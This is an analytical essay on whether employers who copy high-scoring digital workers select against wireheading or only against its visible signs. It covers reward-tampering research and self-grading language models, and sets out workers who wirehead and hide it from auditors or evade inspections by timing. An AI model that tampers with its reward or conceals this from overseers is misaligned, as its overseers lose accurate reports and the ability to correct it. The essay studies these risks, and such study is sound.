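# Selection for the appearance of not wireheading among copied digital workers

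## Digital workers, their copies and the editing of reward

A digital worker is a software mind that does paid work and that people can copy, pause, test and delete. The best-studied example, still hypothetical, is the brain emulation, a computer model of one person's brain that is accurate enough to do that person's job. Most writing on the subject is about how cheap copying would affect wages, values and politics. A narrower question is what would motivate the workers. Human minds and many artificial ones learn from an internal signal that marks some outcomes as better than others. A mind that runs as software might find a way to turn that signal up without doing anything to earn it, which is usually called wireheading. An employer would presumably rather not copy a worker who does this, but employers see only the work and the results of any inspections they run, and neither directly shows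 why the worker works.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. An employer who uses an emulated worker therefore gets the original person's motives, and the mechanisms of pleasure and boredom behind them, as well as the person's skills.

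Building a brain emulation would mean recording a living brain's activity, then slicing and imaging the brain to map its wiring, and fitting a computer model to both. Neuroscientists have complete wiring maps of adult fruit-fly brains, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) presents one of a male fly. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method yet captures the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, estimates that human brain emulation is a few decades away.

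### One worker, many copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared emulation to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do by understanding the program's language without understanding the program itself. He then considered how such a mind would affect the labour market. Suppose a contract lawyer exists as software and is indifferent to whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, and the copy can support itself by drafting contracts, even if it starts out in debt for its hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until the wage for contract law falls to the lowest she will accept. A few lawyers who think like this are enough to produce this result, provided there are too many of them to fix prices among themselves. Other lawyers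 lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers has risen, and a large fraction of those working are copies of the same lawyer.

Hanson later gave the scenario a whole book, *The Age of Em* (2016), "em" being his short word for an emulation. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware once people have scanned about a thousand humans and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. He explained the arithmetic to Gizmodo, and in symbols it comes to

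*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *c*

where *w* is the wage, *h* the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* the cost of training a worker for the job, *n* the number of trained copies, and *c* whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job. The middle term does most of the work. With invented numbers, and leaving *c* aside: if hardware costs $5,000 over a copy's working life and training costs $1 million, ten copies must each earn $105,000 to break even, and a million copies must each earn $5,001. So it pays to train one worker extremely well and then copy that worker as often as the market will bear. Skill also stops commanding a premium. In a passage of the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson points out that the most able em can be just as plentiful as any other.

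Deletion matters nearly as much as copying. People are much better at their jobs at some hours than at others, and Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an employer could use this. The employer saves a worker's state at regular intervals and picks the one from the moment of peak productivity as a template. Whenever a short task comes up, the employer starts a copy from the template, lets it do the task and deletes it. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who reviewed Hanson's book on his blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well once. Every working copy starts from that morning and stops when it gets tired, so no copy ever needs to sleep again. Hanson calls copies that last a working day or less "spurs" and expects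 them to do most of the work. They cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learns on the job is lost.

Templates can also improve from one round to the next. Shulman describes an employer who teaches thousands or millions of copies by different methods, tests them all, makes the best performers the template for the next generation and deletes the rest. All the copies and modified descendants of one template form a lineage (Hanson's nearest term is "clan", which means all the copies of one human). When wages are close to the cost of hardware, a lineage that is even modestly more productive can outbid the others for computing power, and workers in the others who live on their wages can then no longer afford to run.

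Shulman argues mainly that competition would produce "superorganisms", lineages whose members accept deletion for the sake of aims they share. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that shared values are worth the effort of maintaining them, and points out that the copy with the best average over many tasks may be worse at each of them than a specialist. He therefore expects about a thousand successful clans to take most of the wages. He does agree that the workers in a given range of tasks would all be copies of the same intensely trained em, which is the part of Shulman's argument that bears on wireheading.

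All of this rests on assumptions, most of them Hanson's. He assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, that enough ems agree to copying and do not organise to keep wages up, and that artificial intelligence is less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. He also assumes that people can change ems only by "a limited set of tweaks", because brains are complex and poorly understood. In *Alexander on Age of Em* he gives another argument for this last assumption. Rest breaks and wandering attention help people to be productive, so an employer would do better to repair and repurpose human traits than to remove them. In his 1994 essay, the era of uploads ends when people learn to modify minds substantially. Shulman allows for more drastic changes, imagining employers who alter the emulation software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Most such alterations would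 leave the worker impaired or mentally ill, but a few might raise output, and employers could delete the failures with little loss. Under strong enough competition, he argues, firms might have to adopt changes that raise productivity even at some risk of insanity or altered values.

The assumption about artificial intelligence has held up worst, since AI systems have advanced much further than emulations. The economics still applies when the workers are AI systems, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applies it to them in *What fully automated firms will look like*. In his sketch, a firm spreads the cost of training over thousands of copies, pays only for computing power to fill a role, and copies whole teams that have worked well. Patel gives the sketch a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. It includes the claim that a firm of copies would have no principal-agent problem, meaning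 that the workers would pursue what the firm wants from them, but wireheading could lead them to pursue something else.

### Wireheading and reward tampering

Alexander complains in his review that Hanson wrote a book about emulated minds without using the word "wireheading". The original wires were electrodes that James Olds and Peter Milner put into the brains of rats in 1954. The rats could stimulate a reward area by pressing a lever, and they pressed it until they forgot to eat and sleep. Hanson's limit on tweaks does not obviously rule out the same thing in an em, because the experiment required a wire in roughly the right place and very little understanding of the brain. In an emulation, according to Slate Star Codex, a line of code would replace the surgery.

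The more exact vocabulary comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system (an "agent") learns to collect as much reward as it can. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering as improper influence by the agent on any part of the reward process. That process includes the function that turns information about the world into a number, the mechanism that gathers the information, and often some way for a user to correct the function. An agent can tamper with the function itself, which is the usual sense of wireheading, or with its input. "Gaming" a reward, which means collecting it in an unintended way while the process stays intact, does not count as tampering.

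Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. Two settings, one for diamonds and one for rocks, determine whether each object in the goal area earns +1 or −1. At the start they are reversed, so rocks earn +1 and diamonds earn −1. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the settings change to what the user intended. But each setting also has its own square on the grid, and the agent flips the setting by stepping on that square. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both to +1 and then push every object it can find into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it receives 3 at each step, while by the user's standard it has earned 1 − 2 = −1.

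An agent has no reason to make its reward function more generous if it ranks its plans by its current function rather than the one it would have after the edit. In Everitt and colleagues' grid example, if such an agent considers how a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. This also counts as tampering, because the agent has dodged the correction. If it ignores the effect of future corrections, it neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds. Whether an agent tampers therefore depends on how it weighs its own future, as well as on whether it has access to the controls. Digital workers could plausibly differ in this respect while being equally good at their jobs, and selection could act on that difference.

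### Private reward and the employer's score

The grid has two quantities, the reward the agent receives and the reward the user intended. A digital worker's situation adds a third, the score, which is the employer's measure of the worker's output. The worker's private reward is the internal signal that motivates it and from which it learns, and corresponds to the reward the agent receives on the grid. The employer bases copying decisions on the score and hopes that it tracks the intended task, but the score is another measurement, and it is outside the worker's mind.

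A worker's score and her private reward can change separately, as in the case of Hanson's contract lawyer. Suppose her score is the number of contracts that pass a client's review, and her private reward is the satisfaction of closing a gap in a clause. If she edits herself so that this satisfaction is always at its maximum, she is wireheading, and her score doesn't change unless the edit affects how she works. If she breaks into the employer's records and raises the count, she has tampered with the score, but she feels no better unless she cares about the count. If she splits one contract into three, she is gaming the score without tampering with anything. "Reward tampering" covers the first two cases, and "wireheading" covers only the first.

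Alexander imagines bosses, rather than the workers themselves, holding the switch to employees' reward centres. Such an employer could tie private reward directly to the score, so that a worker felt pleasure when the count of approved contracts went up. This would bring the worker's reward in line with the score, but a worker who could falsify the count would also feel rewarded for doing so.

### Who does the selecting

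A digital worker's fitness is the expected number of copies that people make of it in the next round. An employer, the buyers and lenders in a market, and whoever chooses the next template all influence that number, and they have different evidence.

Besides checking the score, an employer can carry out an audit, which is an inspection meant to find tampering. Shulman, writing about loyalty, mentions psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the emulation's software. Hanson puts more emphasis on ordinary commercial methods such as track records and pay for performance. He recognizes that workers may try to game a firm's evaluations, and he expects a clan's concern for its reputation to limit this.

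Buyers and lenders are further away. They know the price, the quality of the work, and how other copies from the same lineage have behaved. In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that lenders might refuse credit to an upload if any other copy in its family had deliberately defaulted, so one copy's misconduct could harm the whole lineage. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats markets and evolution as an outer check on the faster learning inside firms and organisms. Patel borrows the idea, describing profit and loss as a slow but unbiased feedback loop. This loop carries information about a worker's private reward only where that reward has affected the results, though it may well be unbiased about profit. The outside shareholders in Patel's automated firm know almost nothing about what happens inside it.

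Firms usually choose a template using the same scores and audits, but the choice has a much larger effect, since misjudging a template may leave a firm with a million bad employees instead of the one it would get by misjudging a human recruit. Hanson notes that because only the best trainee is copied, it is useful for trainees to vary widely, whereas working copies should be as uniform as possible. Copying the winner reproduces its entire mind. Shulman observes that copies begin with the motives, loyalties and dispositions of the saved state, and there is no reason a habit of wireheading, or of hiding it, would be an exception.

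A spur that starts wireheading at noon and stops running at six leaves no descendants unless someone saves its state in between and copies it. Copying spreads every trait the template had when it was saved, including traits nobody had measured. An employer who copies the highest scorers and deletes workers that fail an audit is selecting for scores and audit results, and hopes to get a certain kind of mind with them. This selection might favour workers who do not wirehead or workers who only appear not to, depending on how closely a worker's private reward is tied to its score and to anything an audit can detect.

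## The case that competition removes wireheading workers

Suppose Hanson's contract lawyer wireheads, so that an open gap in a clause leaves her as satisfied as a closed one. She presumably closes fewer gaps. Fewer of her contracts pass review, and her employer copies a colleague instead. After enough rounds of this, nearly every lawyer on the market descends from a template that left its reward alone, although nobody ever looked for wireheading. The argument has four premises:

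1. Wireheading lowers a worker's output.
2. The loss shows in the score.
3. Employers copy workers according to their scores.
4. Copies inherit the tendency to wirehead.

If any of these assumptions is plainly false, selecting workers by score won't reduce wireheading. More likely, each holds to some degree, and their combined strength determines how many rounds of copying it takes to remove the wireheaders.

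Brian Tomasik (2014) gives the evolutionary version of the argument in *How Likely is Wireheading?* Reward signals motivate animals to do things that help them survive and reproduce, but an animal that can fake the signals spends its time doing that instead. Drug addicts who care more about the next dose than about food, sex or power are less likely to pass on their genes. If a drug is common enough in the environment, later generations will descend mostly from animals that did not find it very rewarding. When Tomasik asked the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber whether AIs were likely to wirehead, Schmidhuber answered that the ones that did not would be the ones to survive.

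Animals differ from digital workers in two relevant ways. An animal that neglects to eat leaves fewer offspring whether or not anyone measures its eating, so the evolutionary version of the argument does not depend on scores or employers. Most animals also cannot wirehead on purpose. Tomasik points out that no nerve fibres run from the brain's centres of deliberate control to the connections that store its beliefs, so an animal running from a predator cannot decide to believe it is lying on a beach. A mind that can edit its own software has no such barrier. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, expect uploads to have higher-level access to their reward function and therefore think they are likely to wirehead. The rarity of wireheading among wild animals is weak evidence about workers who have this access.

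### Workers who would refuse

Tomasik also argues, without relying on selection, that many agents would not want to wirehead because they judge the act by their current goals. He adapts the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine" into a device that would make you believe that you, your family and the world were all perfectly happy. You would have no complaints once inside, but you decide before entering, and if you care about your actual children, you can foresee that nobody will be looking after them.

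He suspects that the difference depends on when the agent evaluates its choices. Suppose an agent could rewrite its own code so that it always reports maximal reward. The rewrite is its best option by the standards it will have afterwards, but a disaster by its current standards, since it expects to stop pursuing everything it now wants. The agents on Everitt and colleagues' grid differed in the same way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a more general 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, in which self-modification is harmless for an agent that evaluates futures with its current utility function (its numerical ranking of outcomes). It is dangerous for a "hedonistic" agent, which evaluates each future with the function it would have in that future. An agent that ignores the effects of self-modification is also at risk.

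If most digital workers judge changes to themselves by their present goals, few will choose to wirehead, and competition will have few wireheaders to remove. Tomasik calls this argument speculative, though, and mentions having heard of actual AIs that wireheaded. He also allows for accidents, such as an agent that edits itself without realising that the edit will corrupt its goals. Brain emulations may also inherit human inconsistency. Some people who would refuse the experience machine still drink too much, and an emulation of such a person would have both dispositions. Present goals also don't always count against a small edit. A lawyer who wants to draft good contracts but finds the work dull might reasonably decide, by her current standards, to make herself enjoy it somewhat more. The argument therefore gives strong grounds to expect workers to refuse all-consuming wireheading, but much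 weaker grounds to expect them to refuse mild edits.

### What wireheading does to output

For emulations, the most relevant evidence comes from brains. The usual example of a worker ruined by wireheading is the rats that Olds and Milner implanted with electrodes, but Turchin and Denkenberger point out that nobody observed those rats starving to death, because the experimenters killed them for examination. In a 1964 experiment, Aryeh Routtenberg did find rats starving themselves, and he measured the weight they lost. Turchin and Denkenberger also describe a patient from a 1986 case report who had an electrode in her brain for chronic pain and found that it gave her erotic sensations. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family, which would have made her a poor candidate for copying.

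Drug experiments on monkeys gave more varied results. In a 1976 study by Johanson and colleagues, which Turchin and Denkenberger quote at length, monkeys could inject themselves with stimulants almost without limit. Most of those on cocaine or amphetamines died in under five days. But one monkey that survived all 29 days of access was eating its normal amount again by day 13. After that, its food intake had no systematic relation to its drug intake, so the damage was hard to detect from its eating.

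Experiments on artificial agents allow better control. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents by reinforcement learning to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small simulated grid. Reaching the goal paid up to 1. To help the agents learn, Metoyer added an internal reward modelled on the relief of hunger. Each agent had three needs, which grew over time and fell when the agent saw something new, picked up an object or changed the state of a door. With *D* as the sum of the squares of the three needs, the internal reward at each step was the fall in *D*:

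*r*<sub>t</sub> = *D*<sub>t</sub> − *D*<sub>t+1</sub>

Some agents also had an action that set all three needs to zero at no cost, which is wireheading in a very simple form.

The design limits what an agent can gain from the reset. Over an episode of *T* steps, the internal rewards sum to *D*<sub>0</sub> − *D*<sub>T</sub>, and since *D* cannot be negative, the total cannot exceed *D*<sub>0</sub>. Each need starts at 0.5, so the maximum is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, however often the agent presses. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid and found that an agent that pressed once or twice and also reached the goal could collect at least 1.46 on every one. The agents could therefore earn the most reward by tampering a little and also doing the job.

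The agents did not learn this. Those with the reset solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

A follow-up study is closer to what an employer does. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) describes a search through 240 candidate internal rewards, which kept one whose agents had learned their tasks well. Metoyer then retrained agents with this reward, 20 with a free reset and 20 without. Their success rate, averaged over the whole of training, was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. All 20 runs without the reset ended with the task solved, compared with 4 of the 20 with it. Agents with no internal reward averaged 0.286, so a reward that agents could fill for themselves was worse than none.

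The search selected for performance while the reset was absent, and the reward it selected gave no protection against the reset. Metoyer concludes that a selection environment "can only select against failures it contains." If so, a lineage's long record of high output from before its members could edit their rewards gives an employer little evidence of how they will behave once they can.

The agents in both studies started out knowing nothing and mostly never learned the task, so neither study involved a skilled worker who tampers in moderation. In the first study, 77 runs with the reset reached the goal at some point and later failed, and in only 7 of those had the agent partly learned the task before its success declined. These agents are like a trainee who finds the switch on her first day. An employer would never choose her as a template, so the argument from competition works well at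 this stage, before any copying starts.

Agents showed something closer to moderation when Metoyer penalized each press of the reset. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs solved the first task. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did, and in 7 of them the agent did its job while still tampering, pressing the reset at least once per episode on average. But those 20 runs as a group learned more slowly than runs with no reset action, with an average success rate of 0.601 against 0.901.

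Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models that already had some skill, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but its reward depended on the actual quality of the answer. On summaries, Llama's self-awarded reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. Its accuracy reached about 0.20 when it gave no grades and its reward came from an outside measure.

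Control over the reward explained only part of the inflation in grades. Models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it earned them nothing. The inflation also varied by task, and was only about 0.20 on film reviews.

Mistral is the closest case to a competent tamperer, because it inflated its arithmetic grades and still got 75 percent of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that sufficiently capable models may treat task performance and tampering as two sources of reward that add up. A simpler explanation is that Mistral may simply have kept its arithmetic skill because training neither rewarded nor penalized it. A model in this condition chooses both an answer and a grade, but its reward depends only on the grade, so an answer with full marks earns 1 whether it is right or wrong. A digital worker who kept her ordinary satisfaction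 in good work and tampered only to add a little more would have more reason to keep working than Mistral had.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tested 56 fully trained models, according to Fortune (2026). The center's *AI Wellbeing* describes "euphorics", inputs that researchers optimised until models strongly preferred them. Euphorics made models behave as though they felt better without hurting their capabilities, so a trained mind can apparently keep its skills in an artificially good state. In contrived settings, however, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life, and the center also reports strong, repetitive drug-seeking. The researchers controlled the supply of euphorics, and the drug-seeking suggests that a model which controlled its own supply might use those skills less.

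There is therefore good evidence that wireheading lowers the output of beginners and heavy users. These experiments give no reason to expect a large immediate loss from a skilled worker who tampers a little. Her output is still likely to fall over time, because she also learns from her private reward. If a lawyer's satisfaction no longer depends on closing gaps, she gets no signal that her habits need to change when the law changes, though this hardly matters for a spur that runs for eight hours.

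### From lost output to lost copies

The premises about scores and copying determine what happens to a loss once it exists. Suppose wireheading costs a worker a fraction *d* of her output, a share *v* of that loss shows in her score, and each 1 percent off the score costs her *b* percent of her copies. For small losses, her lineage then loses roughly

*s* = *d* × *v* × *b*

of its copies in each round, relative to its rivals. With invented numbers, if she loses 4 percent of her output, half of the loss shows, and *b* is 5, then *s* is 10 percent. If only one part in two hundred of the same loss shows, *s* is 0.1 percent. The employer loses just as much work in both cases.

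If *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting ratio of wireheaders to non-tamperers, the ratio after *t* rounds is

*R*<sub>t</sub> = *R*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *s*)<sup>t</sup>

| Copies lost per round, relative to rivals | Share of the starting ratio left after 50 rounds | Rounds needed to halve the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 1% | 61% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 693 |

With one round of copying a month, competition halves the ratio of costly wireheaders in about seven months. For the cheapest kind in the table it takes nearly 58 years. Competition removes costly wireheading quickly and cheap wireheading hardly at all, where "costly" means costly in copies. A habit that does a great deal of damage outside the employer's measurements counts as cheap. (An audit that catches tamperers adds to *s* without going through output.)

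Scores are also noisy, which hides small losses. Suppose a non-tamperer averages 100 points per task and a wireheader averages 99, and each worker's scores have a standard deviation of 5. If each does one task, the wireheader gets the higher score 44 percent of the time. If each does 100 tasks and the employer compares averages, this falls to 8 percent. But if the wireheader averages 99.9, her chance after 100 tasks is back at 44 percent. Because the loss is one tenth the size, the employer needs a hundred times as many tasks, or 10,000 from each worker, to bring it down to 8 percent.

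Copying makes such testing cheaper than it is with human employees. Shulman's employer, with thousands of copies to test, could run 10,000 tasks in an afternoon. The expense might be worthwhile, because in a workforce of a million copies, a loss of 0.1 percent equals the output of a thousand workers. Selection against small visible losses should therefore be strongest for the most-copied templates. But more testing with the same score won't detect losses that the score doesn't measure.

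How closely copying follows scores, *b*, depends on the market. It is large when wages are near the cost of hardware, and long contracts, regulation or organised workers would make it smaller. In the extreme case, a firm copies only the highest scorer and deletes everyone else. The smooth decline in the table describes a market with many lineages, not a firm where one contest determines the whole workforce. If such a firm judges the two workers in the last example on one task each, it has a 44 percent chance of employing only wireheaders. Stronger competition therefore removes wireheading faster only if scores reliably distinguish the workers who wirehead from those who don't.

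### Tampering that starts after copying

The premise about inheritance looks the safest, since a copy starts with everything in the saved state. But a worker can also take up wireheading later, by discovering it or learning it from someone else. Suppose that a fraction *u* of the workers who don't wirehead take it up each round, that nobody gives it up, and that employers save the changed workers and copy from them. Selection removes wireheaders as new ones appear, and their share of the workforce settles at *u*/*s*, where *s* is the fraction by which wireheading reduces a worker's copies per round. If one in a thousand takes it up each round, wireheaders settle at 1 percent of the workforce when *s* is 10 percent, and at 10 percent when *s* is 1 percent. If *s* is 0.1 percent or less, everyone ends up wireheading.

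An employer can prevent this build-up by always copying from a template that predates the habit. New copies can pick it up again, though, and if they are all alike and face the same opportunities, many probably will. Copies then inherit their susceptibility to the habit, much as Tomasik's animals inherit how rewarding they find a drug. Competition can still favour templates whose copies resist, as long as tampering starts early enough in a copy's life to affect its score.

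Turchin and Denkenberger describe a more alarming scenario, in which reward stimulation spreads faster than people feel its costs. They write mainly about humans and list what would make a method of stimulation dangerous to a whole civilisation. People could pass it on as pure knowledge, it would be simple to use, and users would have a motive to share it. It would also seem harmless at first, and its long-term effects would become obvious only after it was widespread. An edit to a digital worker's reward system could fit this description closely, because it would be information that any worker with the same software could apply.

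Wireheading can spread despite competition if wireheaders share it with other workers. Suppose wireheading loses a lineage 10 percent of its copies per round, but the remaining wireheaders each recruit an average of 0.2 other workers per round. While wireheaders are still rare, the ratio of wireheaders to non-tamperers grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 each round. Over 50 rounds the ratio grows to about 47 times its starting value, whereas without recruitment it would fall to 0.5 percent of that value. With a 10 percent loss, wireheading spreads as long as each wireheader recruits more than one other worker every nine rounds. With a 0.1 percent loss, about one recruit every thousand rounds is enough.

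A delay in the harm from wireheading makes the problem worse, because selection can't act against the harm until it lowers a worker's score. Selection may even favour wireheading for a while. Turchin and Denkenberger note that some stimulants, including amphetamines, improve people's social functioning at first. If an edit made workers more energetic for a month before their judgement deteriorated, their scores would rise during that month, and employers who copied the top scorers would spread the edit.

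Turchin and Denkenberger expect natural selection to overcome any new form of reward stimulation in the long run, perhaps by favouring minds that follow rules more and rewards less, but they worry about whether there will be enough time. They take some comfort in human diversity, because people vary in their tendency to addiction and are unlikely all to do the same thing at once. A workforce copied from one template lacks that protection, since an edit that appeals to one worker will probably appeal to the rest. But its employer, unlike any human society so far, can delete the workforce and start again from a state saved before the edit appeared, if it notices the problem and still has a clean copy.

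## Workers who look alike to an employer

An employer who wants to start again from a clean copy has to know which copies are clean. Suppose a firm has five contract lawyers with the same record, which consists of good scores and no failed audits. They could still be five different kinds of worker:

- The non-tamperer by preference could edit her reward but doesn't want to.
- The prevented worker leaves her reward alone, but would edit it if she could get away with it. Either a lock stops her or she is afraid of the consequences.
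- The moderate tamperer wireheads a little, works as well as the others and does nothing to hide the habit. No auditor has happened to look in the right place.
- The concealer wireheads and deliberately hides it in order to stay employed or be copied.
- The mimic wireheads and has no plan to deceive anyone. She passes audits because earlier audits removed the workers who wireheaded in ways that auditors could detect.

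The mimic is the least familiar of these workers. Suppose auditors always inspect in the morning. The firm deletes lineages that wirehead in the morning and keeps copying those that do it in the afternoon. After enough rounds, nearly all the remaining wireheaders do it in the afternoon, although none of them needs to know when the audits are. Weeding can similarly fill a field with weeds that resemble the crop. If the auditors switch to afternoons, they will catch the mimics, but a concealer who hears about the switch will start wireheading in the morning.

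Even someone who could read both their minds would struggle to tell a moderate tamperer who simply likes afternoons from a mimic. They differ in the history of their lineages. That history matters because perhaps one wireheader in twenty would confine the habit to afternoons without morning audits, while almost all would after many rounds of audits.

The two kinds of non-tamperer have different reasons for not tampering. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would increase its reward. A worker behind a lock can't make the edit, while a frightened worker can but expects the punishment to reduce her reward by more than the edit would increase it. The non-tamperer by preference judges the edit by what she wants now, as Tomasik's agents do when they refuse to wirehead. Tomasik also says that simple animals fail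 to fake their rewards because they are "too dumb to know how." A worker who lacks only the knowledge counts as prevented, and may no longer be prevented once a colleague explains how.

### What each worker would do if conditions changed

Three hypothetical changes show how these workers differ. In the first, inspection stops for good. In the second, the employer removes all locks and penalties against tampering. In the third, the worker learns that her employer will delete her tonight, while the locks, rules and audits stay as they are.

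| Worker | Inspection stops | Tampering becomes free | Deletion tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-tamperer by preference | No change | No change | Little change |
| Would tamper, but a lock stops her | No change while the lock holds | Starts tampering | No change while the lock holds |
| Would tamper, but is afraid to | Starts tampering | Starts tampering | Starts tampering, unless she cares about other copies |
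| Moderate tamperer | No change | May tamper more | May tamper more |
| Concealer | Stops hiding, may tamper more | Stops hiding, may tamper more | Stops hiding, unless she cares about other copies |
| Mimic | No change in her, but her descendants may become easier to detect | May tamper more, and more visibly | May tamper more, and more visibly |

The non-tamperer by preference gets "little change" in the last column because her refusal depends partly on having other aims. Ten minutes before deletion, with the last contract filed, she has little left to pursue and might reasonably spend those minutes in bliss. The employer loses nothing unless someone saves her in that state and copies her.

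How the moderate tamperer responds when the edit no longer has drawbacks depends on why she is moderate. Tomasik thinks that a reinforcement learner without boredom or diminishing returns may exploit a single source of reward until it dies of exhaustion. If boredom limits her, removing the drawbacks changes little, unless she can edit her boredom as well. If the drawbacks limit her, she may get much worse, as Metoyer's agents did when the reset had none.

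The frightened worker and the concealer are hard to test because they respond to what they believe about inspection. Hanson expects ems to agree to occasional spells in simulations that they cannot tell from reality at the time. He thinks ems in unusual situations will therefore suspect a simulation and be especially loyal and reliable. An announcement that all inspection has ended would be very unusual, so both workers might keep behaving well for a long time after hearing it, and an employer could easily mistake them for workers who prefer not to tamper.

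### Success, clean audits and deceit

A worker can look successful, meaning she has a high score, pass audits, or deliberately deceive without doing the other two. A brilliant lawyer who wireheads openly has a high score but fails her first competent audit. An honest but mediocre lawyer passes every audit but never looks successful. A lawyer who hides her wireheading clumsily is trying to deceive, but the auditors catch her.

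A worker can deceive her auditors without having tampered with her reward. Suppose auditors treat unusual contentment as a sign of wireheading. A naturally cheerful lawyer who has never tampered may learn to grumble during inspections to keep her job. She is deceiving the auditors, but she isn't a concealer, because she has no tampering to conceal. If the employer later discovers that she was pretending, it will probably conclude, wrongly, that she had tampered.

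What a record shows about a worker depends on how likely each kind of worker was to produce it. By Bayes' rule, among workers with a given record,

(concealers ÷ non-tamperers) after = (concealers ÷ non-tamperers) before × *P*(record | concealer) ÷ *P*(record | non-tamperer)

Two kinds of worker look exactly alike to an employer when the last fraction equals 1. Suppose a workforce starts with nine non-tamperers for every concealer. If both always pass, the ratio is still nine to one after a hundred audits. If a concealer has a 1 percent chance of failing each audit, independently of the others, only 37 percent of concealers pass all hundred, and the ratio rises to about 25 to one. But repeated audits are often not independent. A concealer who has learned to beat one kind of inspection may beat it every time, in which case clean results after the first provide no further evidence.

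In *Ideas wanted: democracy in an Em world*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong asked how democracy could work among copied minds. One suggestion in the comments was to give new copies the vote once they had demonstrably taken on the values of the population. A reply raised a similar worry to the one here. The new minds might have learned to answer so much like typical citizens that no practical course of questioning could tell them apart, while running a program hostile to those values in code that nobody could inspect. A mind could therefore pass the test without having the values it was meant to detect. It wouldn't necessarily be a deceiver, since it might have acquired its answers through training or selection without ever intending to mislead anyone.

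A commenter on Hanson's reply to Shulman at Overcoming Bias is more optimistic about detection. The commenter thinks people who put their own welfare above every group shouldn't expect to fool a superorganism with signals of loyalty, because the signals would be obviously false. That may be true of people who announce their selfishness elsewhere, but the commenter gives no reason to think the signals would look false coming from someone who carefully conceals it, and a mimic isn't signalling at all.

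### Hard cases

Some workers are hard to place. Suppose an employer edits a lawyer so that she loves contract law. Her private reward has certainly gone up, and by way of an edit. It helps to write the reward as

*r* = *a* + *bq*

where *q* is the quality of her work, *b* is how much she enjoys each improvement in it, and *a* is how good she feels regardless. The employer has raised *b*. She still has to draft good contracts to feel the benefit, so her reward encourages what it was meant to encourage. Everitt and colleagues' account of tampering gives the same verdict. A user hopes that the reward function will match the intended one under certain conditions, typically including that the agent leaves the function's code alone, and an agent tampers when it causes such a condition to fail. This lawyer has caused nothing to fail, because her employer made the edit.

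In one of their hypothetical examples, which shows the opposite case, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, replacing its reward function with one that is always at the maximum. This sets *b* to zero and *a* to its maximum in the formula. A lawyer who secretly doubles her own *b* falls between the two cases. She has wireheaded, because she raised her reward directly, but her employer might gladly have made the same change. An employer that wants to prohibit only harmful edits has to check how *b* changed as well as who changed it.

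A worker could instead raise *a* and leave *b* alone. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay that looks for a good case for wireheading, uses "wireheads" for minds that have altered their own reward systems so that they always feel happy. A lawyer could make herself always happy in this way and still feel better after a good contract than after a bad one, by exactly as much as before. If she made the edit herself and her work holds up, she is a moderate tamperer. The algebra doesn't show whether *b* would still motivate somebody who is already very happy, which is an empirical question.

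A lawyer's great enjoyment of her job is poor evidence that someone edited her, because an employer may also get such a lawyer through selection. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that AI minds might be much like slaves and that selection might favour the ones who like it.

A lawyer who tampers only in her paid leisure is easier to classify. She wireheads, because she raises her private reward directly, but her employer may have no reason to object. Tomasik reports a friend's remark that society already drifts towards something like wireheading through junk food, films and video games. Employers rarely mind what their staff watch in the evening, though they would mind if the habit affected the next day's work, for example by making ordinary satisfaction seem flat. The length of a break on the employer's clock may also be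 a poor measure of how much tampering goes on. Hanson expects leisure usually to run faster than work, and if it ran ten times faster, a half-hour break would last five hours for the worker.

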